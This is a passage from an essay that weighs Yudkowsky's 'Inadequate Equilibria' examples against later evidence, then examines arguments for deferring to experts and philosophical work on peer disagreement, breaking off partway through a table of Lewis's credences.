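Hanson also noticed that Yudkowsky expected to outperform the rest of the world on some projects that had to work through institutions. Yudkowsky had argued that MIRI could do better than academia on certain problems because individual donors funded it, so its staff didn't have to compete for publications. This is a reasonable use of the model, since he identified a particular bad incentive and a way to avoid it. But MIRI still had to attract donors and researchers, and the argument that individuals do well when they act for themselves gives no reason to expect MIRI to succeed at attracting them.

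### Testing the model

The model makes predictions that can be checked. If shorting keeps prices down, shares that are hard to short should tend to be overpriced. Yudkowsky cites research by Drechsler and Drechsler, who found that a broad fund of easily shorted shares would have earned returns 5% higher in recent years than ordinary index funds. This supports his account of prices. But any fund manager could have left out the hard-to-short shares without shorting anything, and Yudkowsky didn't know of one who had. By the reasoning he applies to stock markets, somebody should already have done so.

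The model also predicts that institutions will change when their incentives do. He discusses Hyman and Silver's account of deaths under anaesthesia. For over two decades, the death rate stayed at more than a hundred times its present level, although researchers were studying the problem throughout. The profession adopted safety standards in the mid-1980s, and deaths fell sharply. Patients often sued anaesthetists, and those who had ignored the standards were much more likely to lose, so most had a strong reason to comply. New ideas probably helped too, since the improvement began after a 1978 article treated accidents as a problem of how people and equipment work together.

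A similar change happened with infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Yudkowsky reports that these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year, even though a five-item checklist that included hand-washing could cut them by half or more. The infections fell by 43% once hospitals began to adopt such precautions, and a law that tied federal payments to reducing them probably helped. But Yudkowsky knew how both cases had turned out before he explained them. Naming an institution whose incentives are about to change and predicting the result would be more impressive.

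Yudkowsky admits that explaining failures afterwards is too easy. He writes that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can invent an inadequacy story for almost anything, and that people who find inadequacy wherever they look might as well be blind. He recommends checking what else would be true if the story were right. For instance, someone might say that hospitals keep using the harmful infant formula because parents don't really care about their babies. If so, few parents would go to great trouble to get a better formula, but some drove for hours every month to buy it.

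Aaronson had a different objection, which was that in about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he had eventually found one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. That person wasn't trapped in a bad equilibrium, and Aaronson didn't think his friends would have behaved the same way. One reader asked whether the official would have gained anything by helping him, since otherwise doing nothing was the easiest choice. If there was nothing to gain, the model covers his counterexample, as a case where the person making the decision doesn't benefit from making it well. That may well be true of these officials, but if any unhelpful person counts as a case of bad incentives, the model no longer rules much out.

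The investor Peter McCluskey was more satisfied with this part of the book. In his *Book review*, also from 2017, he says that Yudkowsky takes a middle position on how often respected institutions have harmful incentives, between the deference of mainstream sources and the cynicism of most outsiders. He adds that if average voters could easily see how to fix such problems, somebody would have fixed them, so people who think they have found a fix need decent evidence that they are above average in the relevant skills. The book didn't convince him that modesty is generally harmful, but he thought it helped identify areas where modesty does serious damage.

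A reader commenting on *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* made the most useful criticism. Yudkowsky's model estimates how likely a good idea is to have gone unused, but someone with an unused idea needs to know how likely it is to be good. That also depends on how often promising ideas turn out to be good when people try them.

Suppose that 5% do, and that nobody adopts the bad ones for long. In an adequate field, which puts 95% of good ideas to use, the chance that a promising unused idea is good is

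(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%.

In an inadequate field that uses only 20% of good ideas, the chance is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%.

This difference can decide whether an idea is worth testing. To justify a $600 test, success has to be worth about $15,000 in the inadequate field, but more than $200,000 in the adequate one. However badly a field works, though, the idea's chance of success can't rise above its initial 5%. Evidence that an institution is broken can remove a reason to doubt an idea, but people still need some other reason to believe in it.

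Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He says that even when you know a better way to do something, 99 times out of 100 you won't be able to make money from it, and he advises people to keep looking until they find an exception. The reader replied that people already choose ideas that suit their skills and seem neglected, and that Yudkowsky doesn't say how many of those ideas work. If very few do, most people who try them will be worse off, although society may gain from the occasional success. Investors who back many startups can make money this way, but someone who can make only one or two attempts probably can't.

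Yudkowsky says he has no good, repeatable exercises for learning to judge institutions, and advises readers to bet on everything they will be able to check. He once bet against physicists' prediction of a particle called the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of the range of masses it might have. He had read fierce criticism of string theory and suspected that modern theoretical physics wasn't sound enough to make such a prediction reliably, so he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find the particle. Assuming every mass in the range was equally likely, the bet made sense only if his credence in the particle before the search was below about 0.91. Physicists then found it in the remaining 10%. Yudkowsky paid, became more confident in their other claims, such as the existence of dark matter, and made no more bets of that kind.

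## Three examples from the 2017 book and what happened afterwards

Yudkowsky illustrates his model with the Bank of Japan's monetary policy, a home treatment for winter depression, and the intravenous fat that American hospitals gave some infants. In each case he thought an outsider could see that an institution was doing badly. Later evidence at least partly supports all three views, but some specialists had reached each of them before he did.

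### Japan's money supply

In early 2013 Yudkowsky wrote in a draft report that Japan's monetary policy was "utterly deranged", because the central bank was creating too little money. A friend, whom he calls John, asked how he could know. Japan also had a shrinking and ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation, and any of these might explain its slump. Less than a month later the Bank of Japan, with a new governor and under pressure from a new prime minister, set out to double the money supply. According to *Inadequate Equilibria*, Japan's real GDP (its output adjusted for inflation) had been falling and immediately began to grow by 2.3%. Yudkowsky concluded that the economy had been running that far below capacity because it had too little money.

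He was following Scott Sumner and other economists, and while writing the book he found that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too. Earlier Japanese governments had also hinted that the Bank should print more money. He grants that a defender of modesty could call this ordinary dissent among mainstream experts.

The growth figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In official statistics, growth was about 2% in 2013, up from roughly 1.5% in 2012, and it fell close to zero in 2014, when the government raised its consumption tax. Real GDP hadn't been on a falling trend either. In *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, a speech he gave as the Bank's deputy governor, Himino (2025) says that it had grown steadily since 2004 apart from temporary falls in the global financial crisis and the pandemic. Other things also changed after 2013. In *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target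 and Japan's Economy*, Ueda (2024), by then the Bank's governor, attributes part of the recovery to government spending and tax policy and to stronger economies abroad.

A better test is to estimate what would have happened without the extra money. The Bank did this in a review of its policies over the previous 25 years, published in December 2024. According to the Japan Times (2024), a staff paper for the review found that the stimulus raised GDP by as much as 1.8% on average between April 2013 and early 2024, and inflation by as much as 0.7 percentage points. Leika Kihara of Reuters gives a range of 1.3% to 1.8% for GDP. These figures are for the average increase in the level of output, not in its annual growth rate. In an economy of about $5 trillion, the gain is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or roughly $700 billion to $1 trillion over the eleven years. Yudkowsky had written of trillions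 of dollars in lost growth, but he was also counting the years of tight money before 2013, so his figure may not be far off.

Inflation is harder to fit to his diagnosis. In a 2013 speech, the Bank of Japan said its board expected inflation to reach about 2% towards fiscal 2015. Prices stopped falling, but inflation stayed below 2% for years. Ueda says this was partly because firms and households had come to assume that wages and prices hardly move. He also says that women and older people took jobs as the economy improved, which held wages down. This bears on John's objection, because it suggests that too little demand for women's labour was part of the reason few of them were working.

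Inflation rose sharply only when import prices jumped after the start of the pandemic, and it peaked at 4% around the end of 2022. In October 2026 the Bank judged that underlying inflation had reached its 2% target, nearly 14 years after setting it (Jiji Press, *BOJ Says Inflation Generally Consistent with 2 Pct Target*, 2026). The latest figure, which excludes fresh food, shows prices rising 2.2% in the year to October (Xinhua, *Japan's core consumer prices in October rise 2.2 pct year on year*, 2026).

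If Japan's only problem had been too little money, a huge increase should have brought inflation to 2% much sooner. A supporter of Sumner can answer that the Bank still created too little money, and that the 2014 tax rise undid some of the benefit. That may be right, but it makes the original claim harder to test. The evidence fits the more limited claim that the Bank could have made Japan somewhat richer by easing earlier.

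Even this depends largely on the Bank's assessment of its own programme. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute quoted in Arab News, complained that the review concentrated on the benefits and included too little about side effects such as the weak yen. By September 2024 the Bank held more than half of all Japanese government bonds, and critics thought this had encouraged the government to borrow too much. Ueda judges the overall effect positive so far but accepts that the harms could grow.

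Readers had doubted the example from the start. One pointed out in a 2017 comment on *Inadequate Equilibria* that Japan's output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and that unemployment had never gone above 5.6%. The reader also thought a central bank had reason to be cautious, since high inflation is hard to bring down once people expect it.

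Growing at 1.4% a year instead of 2.0% for fifteen years left Japan's output per working-age adult about 8% below what American growth rates would have produced. If easing in those years would have helped about as much as it did after 2013, tight money explains only a fraction of that gap. John was therefore right that other causes mattered, but Yudkowsky was also right that the Bank was making things worse.

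Another reader gave a fair account of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He doesn't expect institutions like the Bank to be reliably right or wrong, so a moderate amount of direct evidence can settle the matter for him. A defender of modesty replied that a modest person could reach the same conclusion. Once people have good reason to distrust the Bank, a modest person would side with economists who have a good record, without needing to follow their arguments. The defender wanted a case in which Yudkowsky had relied on his own knowledge of economics without expert support. This is a good objection, because the experts he trusted and the arguments he found convincing supported the same conclusion, so we can't tell from this case whether his own reading of the arguments added anything.

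### Bright light for winter depression

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. By 2014 she had tried using a lightbox for an hour a day without success, but spending time in the Chilean sun had helped. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light. He spent about $600 to hang 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, which lit the apartment at roughly 2,000 lux. Lux measures how much light falls on a surface. A standard lightbox provides 10,000 lux, but only to someone sitting right in front of it, usually for half an hour.

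Brienne's symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. They improved less in the winter of 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer bulbs.

One recovery is weak evidence for any treatment of depression, because people often get better for other reasons. *BioClock*, the plan for a later trial of light therapy, describes an experiment on 96 patients with winter depression in which 61% of those under bright light recovered within three weeks, compared with 32% of those under dim light. Brienne's case is stronger evidence than a recovery alone, because a weaker treatment had already failed and she did less well in the winter with fewer bulbs. Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the method worked reliably, but he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying for severe cases that had resisted other treatment.

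His book led to a proper trial. In *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 62 patients in Germany to one of two four-week treatments. Thirty put 40 to 70 very bright bulbs in a room at home and spent at least six hours a day there. The other 32 spent half an hour each morning in front of a standard lightbox. Nobody who started treatment dropped out.

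| | Bright room | Lightbox |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 32 |
| Average symptom score at the start | 26.3 | 27.9 |
| Average improvement after four weeks | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Patients reporting side effects | 8 | 4 |

About a fifth of the patients in each group recovered fully. The trial was too small to show which treatment was better. Given how much individual results varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points in favour of the lightbox to 3 points in favour of the bright room. The trial also had no placebo or waiting-list group, so some of the improvement might have happened without treatment.

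Sandkühler and colleagues found one hint that more light does help. In the bright-room group, the light reaching patients' eyes ranged from 500 to 6,800 lux, depending on the size of the room and where the bulbs hung. Patients who got more light than the median improved by 16.7 points on average, and the rest by 8.9. But the researchers didn't assign brightness at random, and the comparison comes from an exploratory analysis of only 30 people. The result is a good reason to run a second trial with brighter rooms, but it is too weak to rely on.

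The trial didn't test Yudkowsky's main claim either. He had proposed the bulbs for people a lightbox hadn't helped, but the trial excluded anyone who had used light therapy in the previous four months and didn't look for patients like Brienne. It supports the idea that a bright room is a workable alternative to a lightbox, which lets patients get on with their day instead of sitting 20 centimetres from a lamp. It is still unknown whether a bright room helps people who have already tried a lightbox without success. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, have since published a plan to test lamps that light a whole room at home with parallel beams, more like sunlight.

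Medicine had also come closer to the idea than Yudkowsky realised. He had searched online and bought a second-hand book on the disorder for $6, but found no test of much brighter or longer light, and he put the odds that one existed at close to even. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm had built brightly lit rooms for research, and *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* reports that researchers later used such rooms for treatment. *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D*, a review of treatments for depression, describes a study in which 50 patients spent up to two hours each weekday in one. Their symptoms eased, and the improvement lasted a month. Sandkühler and colleagues count four studies of light rooms for winter depression and six for other disorders, at between 1,100 and 4,300 lux. Yudkowsky's 2,000 lux was therefore not new, but having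 it at home for most of the day seems to have been.

They think nobody had studied this before because so much light was too expensive until LED bulbs improved. Yudkowsky's explanation was instead that researchers had little to gain from trying unusual treatments. Cheaper bulbs did make the idea practical, but he was able to buy them for $600 several years before anyone ran a trial, and the trial still needed an outsider like him to help raise the money.

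### Fish oil for infants fed through a vein

Some infants can't absorb enough food through the gut, so hospitals feed them through a vein. Over weeks or months this can damage the liver, sometimes fatally. American hospitals used soybean oil as the fat in these feeds. Yudkowsky thought many of these infants should have been getting Omegaven, a fish-oil product that European hospitals already used, and that rules and bad incentives were causing deaths. Here too he was siding with specialists, because doctors at Boston Children's Hospital had given Omegaven to infants for years and reported that damaged livers often recovered.

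The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven in July 2018, eight months after the book came out. This is the clearest success of the three, though the trials were not strong. The FDA relied on two studies in which doctors gave Omegaven to 82 children and compared them with 41 similar children who had received soybean oil in earlier years. Neither study was randomised, so better hospital care in the later years might explain part of the difference in outcomes. The earlier patients had also often received larger doses of fat, and those doses may themselves harm the liver. A 2019 Cochrane review found that the randomised trials were too few and too small to show which fat was better for infants who already had liver disease.

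One reason for the shortage is that doctors who believed fish oil was saving lives were reluctant to give half their patients soybean oil. The approval covers only children who already have the liver condition, and the label says nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents it.

The case supports Yudkowsky's belief that many American infants were missing a useful treatment, but doesn't give a reliable number of deaths. It also makes the delay look less absurd. Wanting a randomised trial before changing how hospitals feed very sick infants was not foolish, even if waiting for one did more harm than good.

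### The failures he reports

Yudkowsky also reports judgments that went badly. He endorsed the theories of Gary Taubes, a journalist who blames obesity on carbohydrates rather than on eating too much, and counts this among his bad mistakes. He tried the Shangri-La diet, which economics bloggers had praised. People on the diet take flavourless, high-calorie food at set times to reduce their appetite. Neither the diet nor his homemade ketogenic drink had a lasting effect on his weight. He lost money to John by betting that AI would improve more slowly on certain measures than it did, and he lost $25 in a bet about the Higgs boson.

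Yudkowsky's own medical judgment was right in one case and wrong in another. A dermatologist had diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and prescribed a steroid cream, which didn't work. Eight years later he read that a fungus is often the cause, ordered an antifungal shampoo from Thailand that was stronger than any he could buy in the United States, and the dandruff largely cleared. One reader pointed out that doctors often treat the likeliest cause first and expect the patient to come back if that fails. When Yudkowsky looked for an answer himself, he knew that the first treatment had failed, which the dermatologist had not known. Another time, his girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour, and he feared brain damage. It was a migraine, and he expects that every nurse they spoke to already knew that.

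| What he believed or tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Bank of Japan was creating too little money | Easing raised output modestly, but inflation stayed below 2% for years |
| A brightly lit home would help his wife | She improved, and a small trial found bright rooms about as good as lightboxes |
| Fish oil would help infants with liver damage | The FDA approved it in 2018 on limited evidence |
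| An antifungal shampoo would cure his dandruff | It largely did |
| Gary Taubes was right about obesity | He now thinks this was badly wrong |
| The Shangri-La diet might work for him | It didn't |
| His own ketogenic drink might control his weight | It didn't |
| AI would improve more slowly on certain measures | He lost the bet |
| Physicists would not find the Higgs boson | He lost $25 |
| His girlfriend's symptoms might mean brain damage | She had a migraine |

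Four of the ten went well. The ten include both beliefs he held firmly and low-effort experiments that he could reasonably try without expecting them to succeed, so 40% is a misleading success rate. If a diet has a 10% chance of working and takes little effort to test, its failure is almost no evidence about the judgment of the person who tried it.

### Why chosen examples can't give a success rate

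Yudkowsky calls the Japanese and winter depression examples cherry-picked. Cherry-picked successes don't show how often someone is right. If two people each disagreed with experts fifty times, and one was right 40 times and the other 10, each could still pick three successes to put in a book. The two books would look equally impressive, and a reader couldn't tell from them which person to trust.

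Now suppose that somebody else picks three disputes at random from each person's fifty. The first person will have been right in all three about half the time, and the second about six times in a thousand. Three successes would then favour the first person by a factor of more than 80, but they provide no such evidence when the person telling the story chooses the examples.

Yudkowsky also reports failures, which is honest and shows that he doesn't think he always wins. But he chose those failures too, so the selection problem remains. He may have left out minor mistakes he forgot or disputes nobody settled.

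Readers' own stories have the same weakness. A former derivatives trader wrote in the comments that his bank had doubted his view that the whole market was underpricing certain currency options. After about a year he got permission to buy some, and made a lot of money. Traders who got the same permission and lost money are less likely to write in. Another reader thought of buying new iPhones on the day of release and reselling them in Argentina, and had reasons why few other people would do it, such as his fluent Spanish. Someone from Argentina replied that import duties, sales tax and customs fees probably left no profit, and warned that people can usually find a plausible reason why their case is special.

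The chosen examples can still refute the claim that an outsider can never be right against an official body, since one good counterexample is enough. Yudkowsky mainly uses them to show what it looks like when an institution fails and an outsider notices, and they do that well. But they don't show how often such judgments are right, which a person needs to know when deciding whether to back their own judgment next time.

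To find out, someone would have to record every disagreement with experts before knowing the answer, along with their own credence, the experts' credence, and a rule for deciding who was right. A person can be right to take unorthodox ideas more seriously than experts do even if most of the ideas fail. Suppose experts give each idea a 5% chance, the person gives each 30%, and 30% turn out to be correct. With the squared-error score that forecasters use, the person would need about fifty independent disputes like these before their expected advantage was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Yudkowsky's three cases and his list of failures total ten, and only the two bets had clear terms.

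Nobody can build such a record on questions that can't be settled yet. One critic listed some on which Yudkowsky had confidently disagreed with expert opinion, including animal consciousness, population ethics and the many-worlds account of quantum mechanics. The critic proposed giving Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics to a representative group of physicists to see whether they changed their minds. If they moved strongly towards his view, that would be evidence for it that didn't depend on his own sense of being right.

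Something similar had already happened in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, where Yudkowsky had devised his own theory. As the critic remembered it, the philosopher David Chalmers sent Yudkowsky's paper to about half a dozen leading decision theorists, and none of them was impressed. That counts against the paper, though the sample is small and their reactions would have depended on the quality of the writing as well as the theory.

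## The defence of deferring to experts, 2013 to 2017

Hardly anyone has kept a proper record of their disagreements with experts, so most people have to decide how far to defer without one. Two writers in the effective altruism movement left much less room for private judgment than Yudkowsky did. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), Nick Beckstead recommends starting from what trustworthy people think and departing from it only for reasons they would accept. Lewis went further in October 2017, a few weeks before Yudkowsky's book came out, arguing that on almost every question you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally competent person.

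### Elite common sense

Beckstead advises people to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls this group's standards "elite common sense". To stop readers from filling the group with people like themselves, he asks for signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept, such as academic or business success. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-quality education. Such people usually defer to physicists about physics and to doctors about medicine, so anyone who follows them will often defer to specialists too.

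Finney had taken the majority's opinion as his default. Beckstead uses a smaller group and also adopts its way of judging evidence. Suppose the group would give your unusual idea odds of 1 to 100, and you then observe something you consider 100 times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. By your own standards, the odds are now even. Beckstead would accept that only if the group, after seeing the observation, would also consider it 100 times as likely. If the group would say five times, the odds are only 1 to 20.

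He recommends testing unusual views by trying to convince such people, which isn't the same as beating them in an argument. A brilliant creationist could out-argue an ordinary high-school student who believes in evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could out-argue the creationist. Beckstead also pays more attention to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons. For example, villagers in Java treated children's night blindness by dripping juice from a lamb's liver into their eyes and then feeding them the rest of the liver. The treatment worked because liver is rich in vitamin A, which the children lacked, though the villagers misunderstood why it worked.

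This approach can fail when specialists keep what they know to themselves. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, gave the example of Blu-ray. Film studios backed the format partly because of its copy protection, which one analyst expected to last ten years. Someone broke it a month after the first protected discs went on sale. Wei Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless, but that the consultants the companies hired had no reason to say so. Beckstead replied that the executives could still have consulted elite common sense, though he accepted that they might have got the wrong answer.

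Yudkowsky objected that people could choose the elite after deciding what they wanted it to say. Most people in the world believe in God and are hard to argue out of it, yet Beckstead thought his method allowed careful atheists to be fairly confident. One of his reasons was a 1998 survey in which only 7% of members of the US National Academy of Sciences reported believing in God. Yudkowsky asked who had decided that scientists, rather than theologians, were the elite on that subject. Beckstead himself had said that his reasons felt uncomfortably close to "lousy contrarian excuses".

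Yudkowsky was willing to use elite opinion as a starting point. He thought it might give a 40% chance that the many-worlds account of quantum mechanics is wrong and only one world exists, which he would then lower to under 1% because of his arguments about simplicity. Beckstead would give those arguments only as much weight as the trustworthy group would. A commenter pointed out that great physicists had discussed the question for nearly a century without agreeing on many-worlds.

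### Why peers should meet in the middle

Lewis begins with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who still disagree about whether a tree is an oak after hearing each other's reasons. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. A third person, Oliver, knows how reliable they are but nothing about trees. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. If the better-judged credence is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, his squared distance from it will be 0.04 in either case. If he sided with Adam, his squared distance would be zero half the time and 0.16 the other half, which averages 0.08.

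Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks that they should each move to 0.6 too. If they refuse, Oliver can profit from them. He could give Beatrice 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the tree is an oak, then sell it to Adam for 75 cents. Both would think they had made a good trade, and Oliver would make 30 cents whatever the tree turned out to be.

Lewis argues that averaging his view with Beatrice's doesn't require Adam to ignore the reasons he knows so well, because they are what led him to 0.8. If Adam gets 0.6 by averaging and then moves back to 0.7 because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he has counted the leaves twice and given his own opinion three times the weight of hers.

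The benefit grows with the number of people. When many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average usually comes closer than almost any single guess. In Lewis's model, guesses scatter around the true number with a standard deviation of s. The typical error of the average of n independent guesses is s/√n, so averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

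Lewis argues that you should move most or all of the way to other people's view when they are better judges than you are. He compares an amateur disagreeing with experts to a sundial disagreeing with an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more about the time from the sundial.

Lewis also imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all agree about something. Overnight each of them loses some ability or information, and they wake up disagreeing and unable to remember what they used to think. Their best guess at the original answer would come from comparing everyone's opinions and giving more weight to those who lost the least. Anyone who relied only on their own opinion would have to hope that their losses cancelled out. Real people were never perfect, but he thinks they are in a similar position.

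### What simple averaging leaves out

The jar example is unusually favourable to averaging because the guesses are independent. Experts who have read the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of their average is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding people shrinks the second term but not the first. If r is 0.3, the typical error is 0.61s with ten people and about 0.55s with a hundred. A hundred such experts are about as accurate together as three independent ones, and a million would be hardly any better.

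This can give an outsider's opinion more weight than a headcount would. If an outsider is as accurate as each of the hundred experts, and her errors are independent of theirs, the best weight for her own guess is about 23%, rather than the 1% from a headcount. If her typical error is twice as large as an expert's, the best weight is about 7%. Lewis can accept these figures, since anyone else who was equally accurate and independent would deserve the same weight. But few amateurs are this independent, because most learned the subject from the experts' books.

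Averaging also goes wrong when people have different evidence for the same conclusion. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and asks an equally qualified colleague, who works it out separately and is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, although the colleague has just confirmed the answer. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying the odds instead. If two people have credences p and q, both should move to

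pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Multiplying would move two peers who are each at 0.7 up to about 0.84, while averaging would leave them at 0.7. The two doctors would move up to more than 99.8% by multiplying. The order in which someone meets their peers also doesn't affect the result of multiplying. With averaging, someone at 0.3 who meets a peer at 0.5 and then one at 0.8 ends at 0.6, but they end at 0.525 if they meet the peers in the opposite order.

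The formula is correct if the peers have independent evidence, started from even odds and have each judged their evidence correctly. Two people who both give a fair die a one in six chance of landing on a six have no evidence to combine, yet the formula would give a chance of 1 in 26. To avoid this, they can multiply their odds and then divide by the odds they both started from. This gives (1/5 × 1/5) ÷ 1/5 = 1/5, which is still a one in six chance.

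Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should move to the midpoint between their credences even if they haven't heard each other's reasons. If they had started from even odds and noticed different things about the tree, they should instead end at about 0.73. Lewis concedes in a footnote that simple averaging isn't quite right, but expects a more precise rule to give nearly the same results, which it often won't. The correction still gives no one a reason to favour their own opinion, because, as Easwaran and colleagues point out, their formula gives the same result whichever person holds which credence. It can also make a consensus harder to resist, since five independent peers at 0.7 together justify a credence of nearly 0.99.

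*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that a listener can sometimes combine people's evidence exactly without seeing it, as when their opinions are about an objective chance, such as how biased a coin is. Suppose one person has seen three heads in four tosses, another has seen one head in two, and both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If each reports how plausible they now find every possible bias, a listener can multiply the two sets of figures and reach the same view as someone who saw four heads in six tosses. Laypeople can therefore sometimes resolve a disagreement between experts, but they need more detail than experts usually give, because a single credence doesn't show how many tosses it is based on.

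### Philosophers on peer disagreement

Lewis took much of his argument from academic philosophers, who call it the equal weight view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists Elga and Christensen among its defenders. Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill that five friends agree to split equally. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, while a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen concludes that he should become about equally confident in the two answers. (He shouldn't decide that the answer is $44, which neither of them has any reason to believe.)

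Suppose each friend gets such sums right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Then exactly one of them is right 18% of the time, with each equally likely to be the one who is right. Both are wrong another 1% of the time, usually with different answers. So when they disagree, each has only about a 47% chance of being right, and someone who stayed 90% confident would be badly overconfident.

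Thomas Kelly argued against this in 2005. He accepted that a peer's belief shows something about how strong the shared evidence is, but denied that it is evidence about the disputed claim itself. People base their beliefs on evidence, so in his view anyone who weighs the evidence and then adds a peer's belief counts the evidence twice. Lewis makes the same objection to people who add their own reasons to an average.

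Kelly would be right if people could be sure that they had weighed the evidence correctly. The restaurant bill determines what each person owes, and the friend's answer doesn't change that. But her answer is a sign that Christensen may have added the bill up wrongly, and he can't rule that out by looking at his own answer again. Kelly later gave peers' opinions some weight, but held that someone who has judged the evidence well needn't change their view as much as someone who has judged it badly. This may be correct about the two people, but it is hard for them to apply, because each believes they are the one who judged the evidence well.

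Other philosophers hold that people can have evidence they cannot share, such as an intuition. The encyclopedia's reply is an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. Two people with equally good eyesight look out over a college lawn, and one sees the dean standing there while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience, but both should become much less sure of what they saw. Private evidence gives you an advantage only if you have some reason to think it is better than the other person's.

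The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also shows that "peer" can mean someone as likely as you to be right when the two of you disagree, or someone as likely as you to be right about a question overall. Janice and Danny often get different answers to their maths homework. In those cases each is right 40% of the time and both are wrong the other 20%, so Danny has no reason to favour his own answer the next time they differ. You might also think that Taylor is as likely as you are to be right about whether the planet is warming, but mainly because you expect her to agree with you. You could still be 95% sure that if she ever denied it, she would be the one who was wrong.

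Defenders of the equal weight view usually say that you need a reason independent of the disagreement to discount a peer's view. Danny may discount Janice's answer because she was tired, but not merely because it differs from his. John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, thinks this rule goes too far if it also stops you from discounting a peer for bad arguments on the disputed question. Suppose you want to know whether sleeping pills work, and you consider Geoff and Hilda equally good judges. On Lewis's view, you can exclude homeopaths from the start because they reason badly about medicine. But if Geoff turns out to use homeopathic arguments about sleeping pills, a strict version of the rule forbids you to demote him. Halstead sees no reason to treat the two cases differently. He says he would be demoting Geoff because Geoff's reasoning is bad, not because "I believe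 his reasoning is bad", and he agrees that the demotion would be wrong if he were mistaken about the reasoning.

The example is convincing, but a crackpot would say the same thing about mathematicians. Halstead answers that the crackpot's real fault is bad reasoning, which is true but doesn't help people find out whether they are making the same mistake. Demotions are safest when they appeal to a flaw most competent people would recognise, as they would with homeopathy. If only people who already reject the conclusion can see the flaw, it gives little reason to demote anyone.

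### How are you better?

People who reject an expert consensus often have an explanation of how the experts went wrong. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Beckstead similarly argues that if you learn that traders are worse at pricing derivatives than you thought, you have no reason to trust your own price unless you are less prone to their mistakes.

An amateur who shows that economists forecast badly has no advantage over them in forecasting unless the amateur forecasts better, and the economists still know more about the subject. If ideology distorts the economists' views, it probably distorts the amateur's too. Some biases do affect only the experts. Drug companies, for example, want their trials to succeed, but it is easier to get a good result for a drug that works, so even their research is some evidence of which drugs work.

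If one group of experts turns out to be useless, there may be another. Someone who shows that academic philosophers can't be trusted about consciousness might find that intelligent people outside universities who have studied it also disagree with them. Lewis also considers excluding part of a group. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely than other philosophers to think that free will can't exist if earlier causes determine everything. An atheist might therefore ignore them, but the remaining philosophers still don't all agree.

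Others think they have evidence that the experts haven't seen. Lewis tells them to estimate what the experts would believe after seeing it, allowing for people's tendency to overrate their own ideas, and then to show the experts the evidence. He also passes on a suggestion for a bet in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert is largely persuaded, and the contrarian pays if not. This would be a good test of many claims, though it assumes that the expert can judge the argument fairly.

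Yudkowsky's supporters might answer that some people have shown they can pick the right disputes. Lewis compares the best-known contrarians to venture capitalists. He thinks their bold claims come true more often than chance, but less than half the time. Support from such a contrarian is a good reason to take an idea more seriously, and possibly to spend years on it, but both the contrarian and everyone else should still expect it to be wrong. Lewis doesn't list the claims or count the successes, so "less than half" is only his impression. He adds that some contrarians with good records may have been lucky.

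Lewis admits that deference would have made people slower to accept some important truths, including that slavery was wrong. He thinks it would also have protected them from mistaken movements, which seem to him to have been more common. Counting cases doesn't settle this, because one moral advance may matter more than several passing errors. But people can act early on a moral doubt without being convinced, and Lewis allows for this.

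Both writers thought their own movement had this problem. Beckstead had seen people meet one very intelligent advocate of a strange idea and move towards the idea because they respected the advocate as a peer. He thought the modest response was to remember all the intelligent people they hadn't met, most of whom rejected the idea. Lewis complained that effective altruists and rationalists praised independent thinking but deferred to a few leaders, and so got the disadvantages of both.

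### Credences for hard cases

Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same movement, asked Lewis for his credences on questions Shulman thought were especially difficult for strong modesty. He expected the answers to be either absurd or secretly based on Lewis's own judgment.

| Claim | Lewis's credence | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.1 | Better-informed people tend to be atheists, but some excellent thinkers are religious |
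| People have free will of a kind that determinism rules out | 0.1 | A substantial minority of philosophers and other intelligent people think so |
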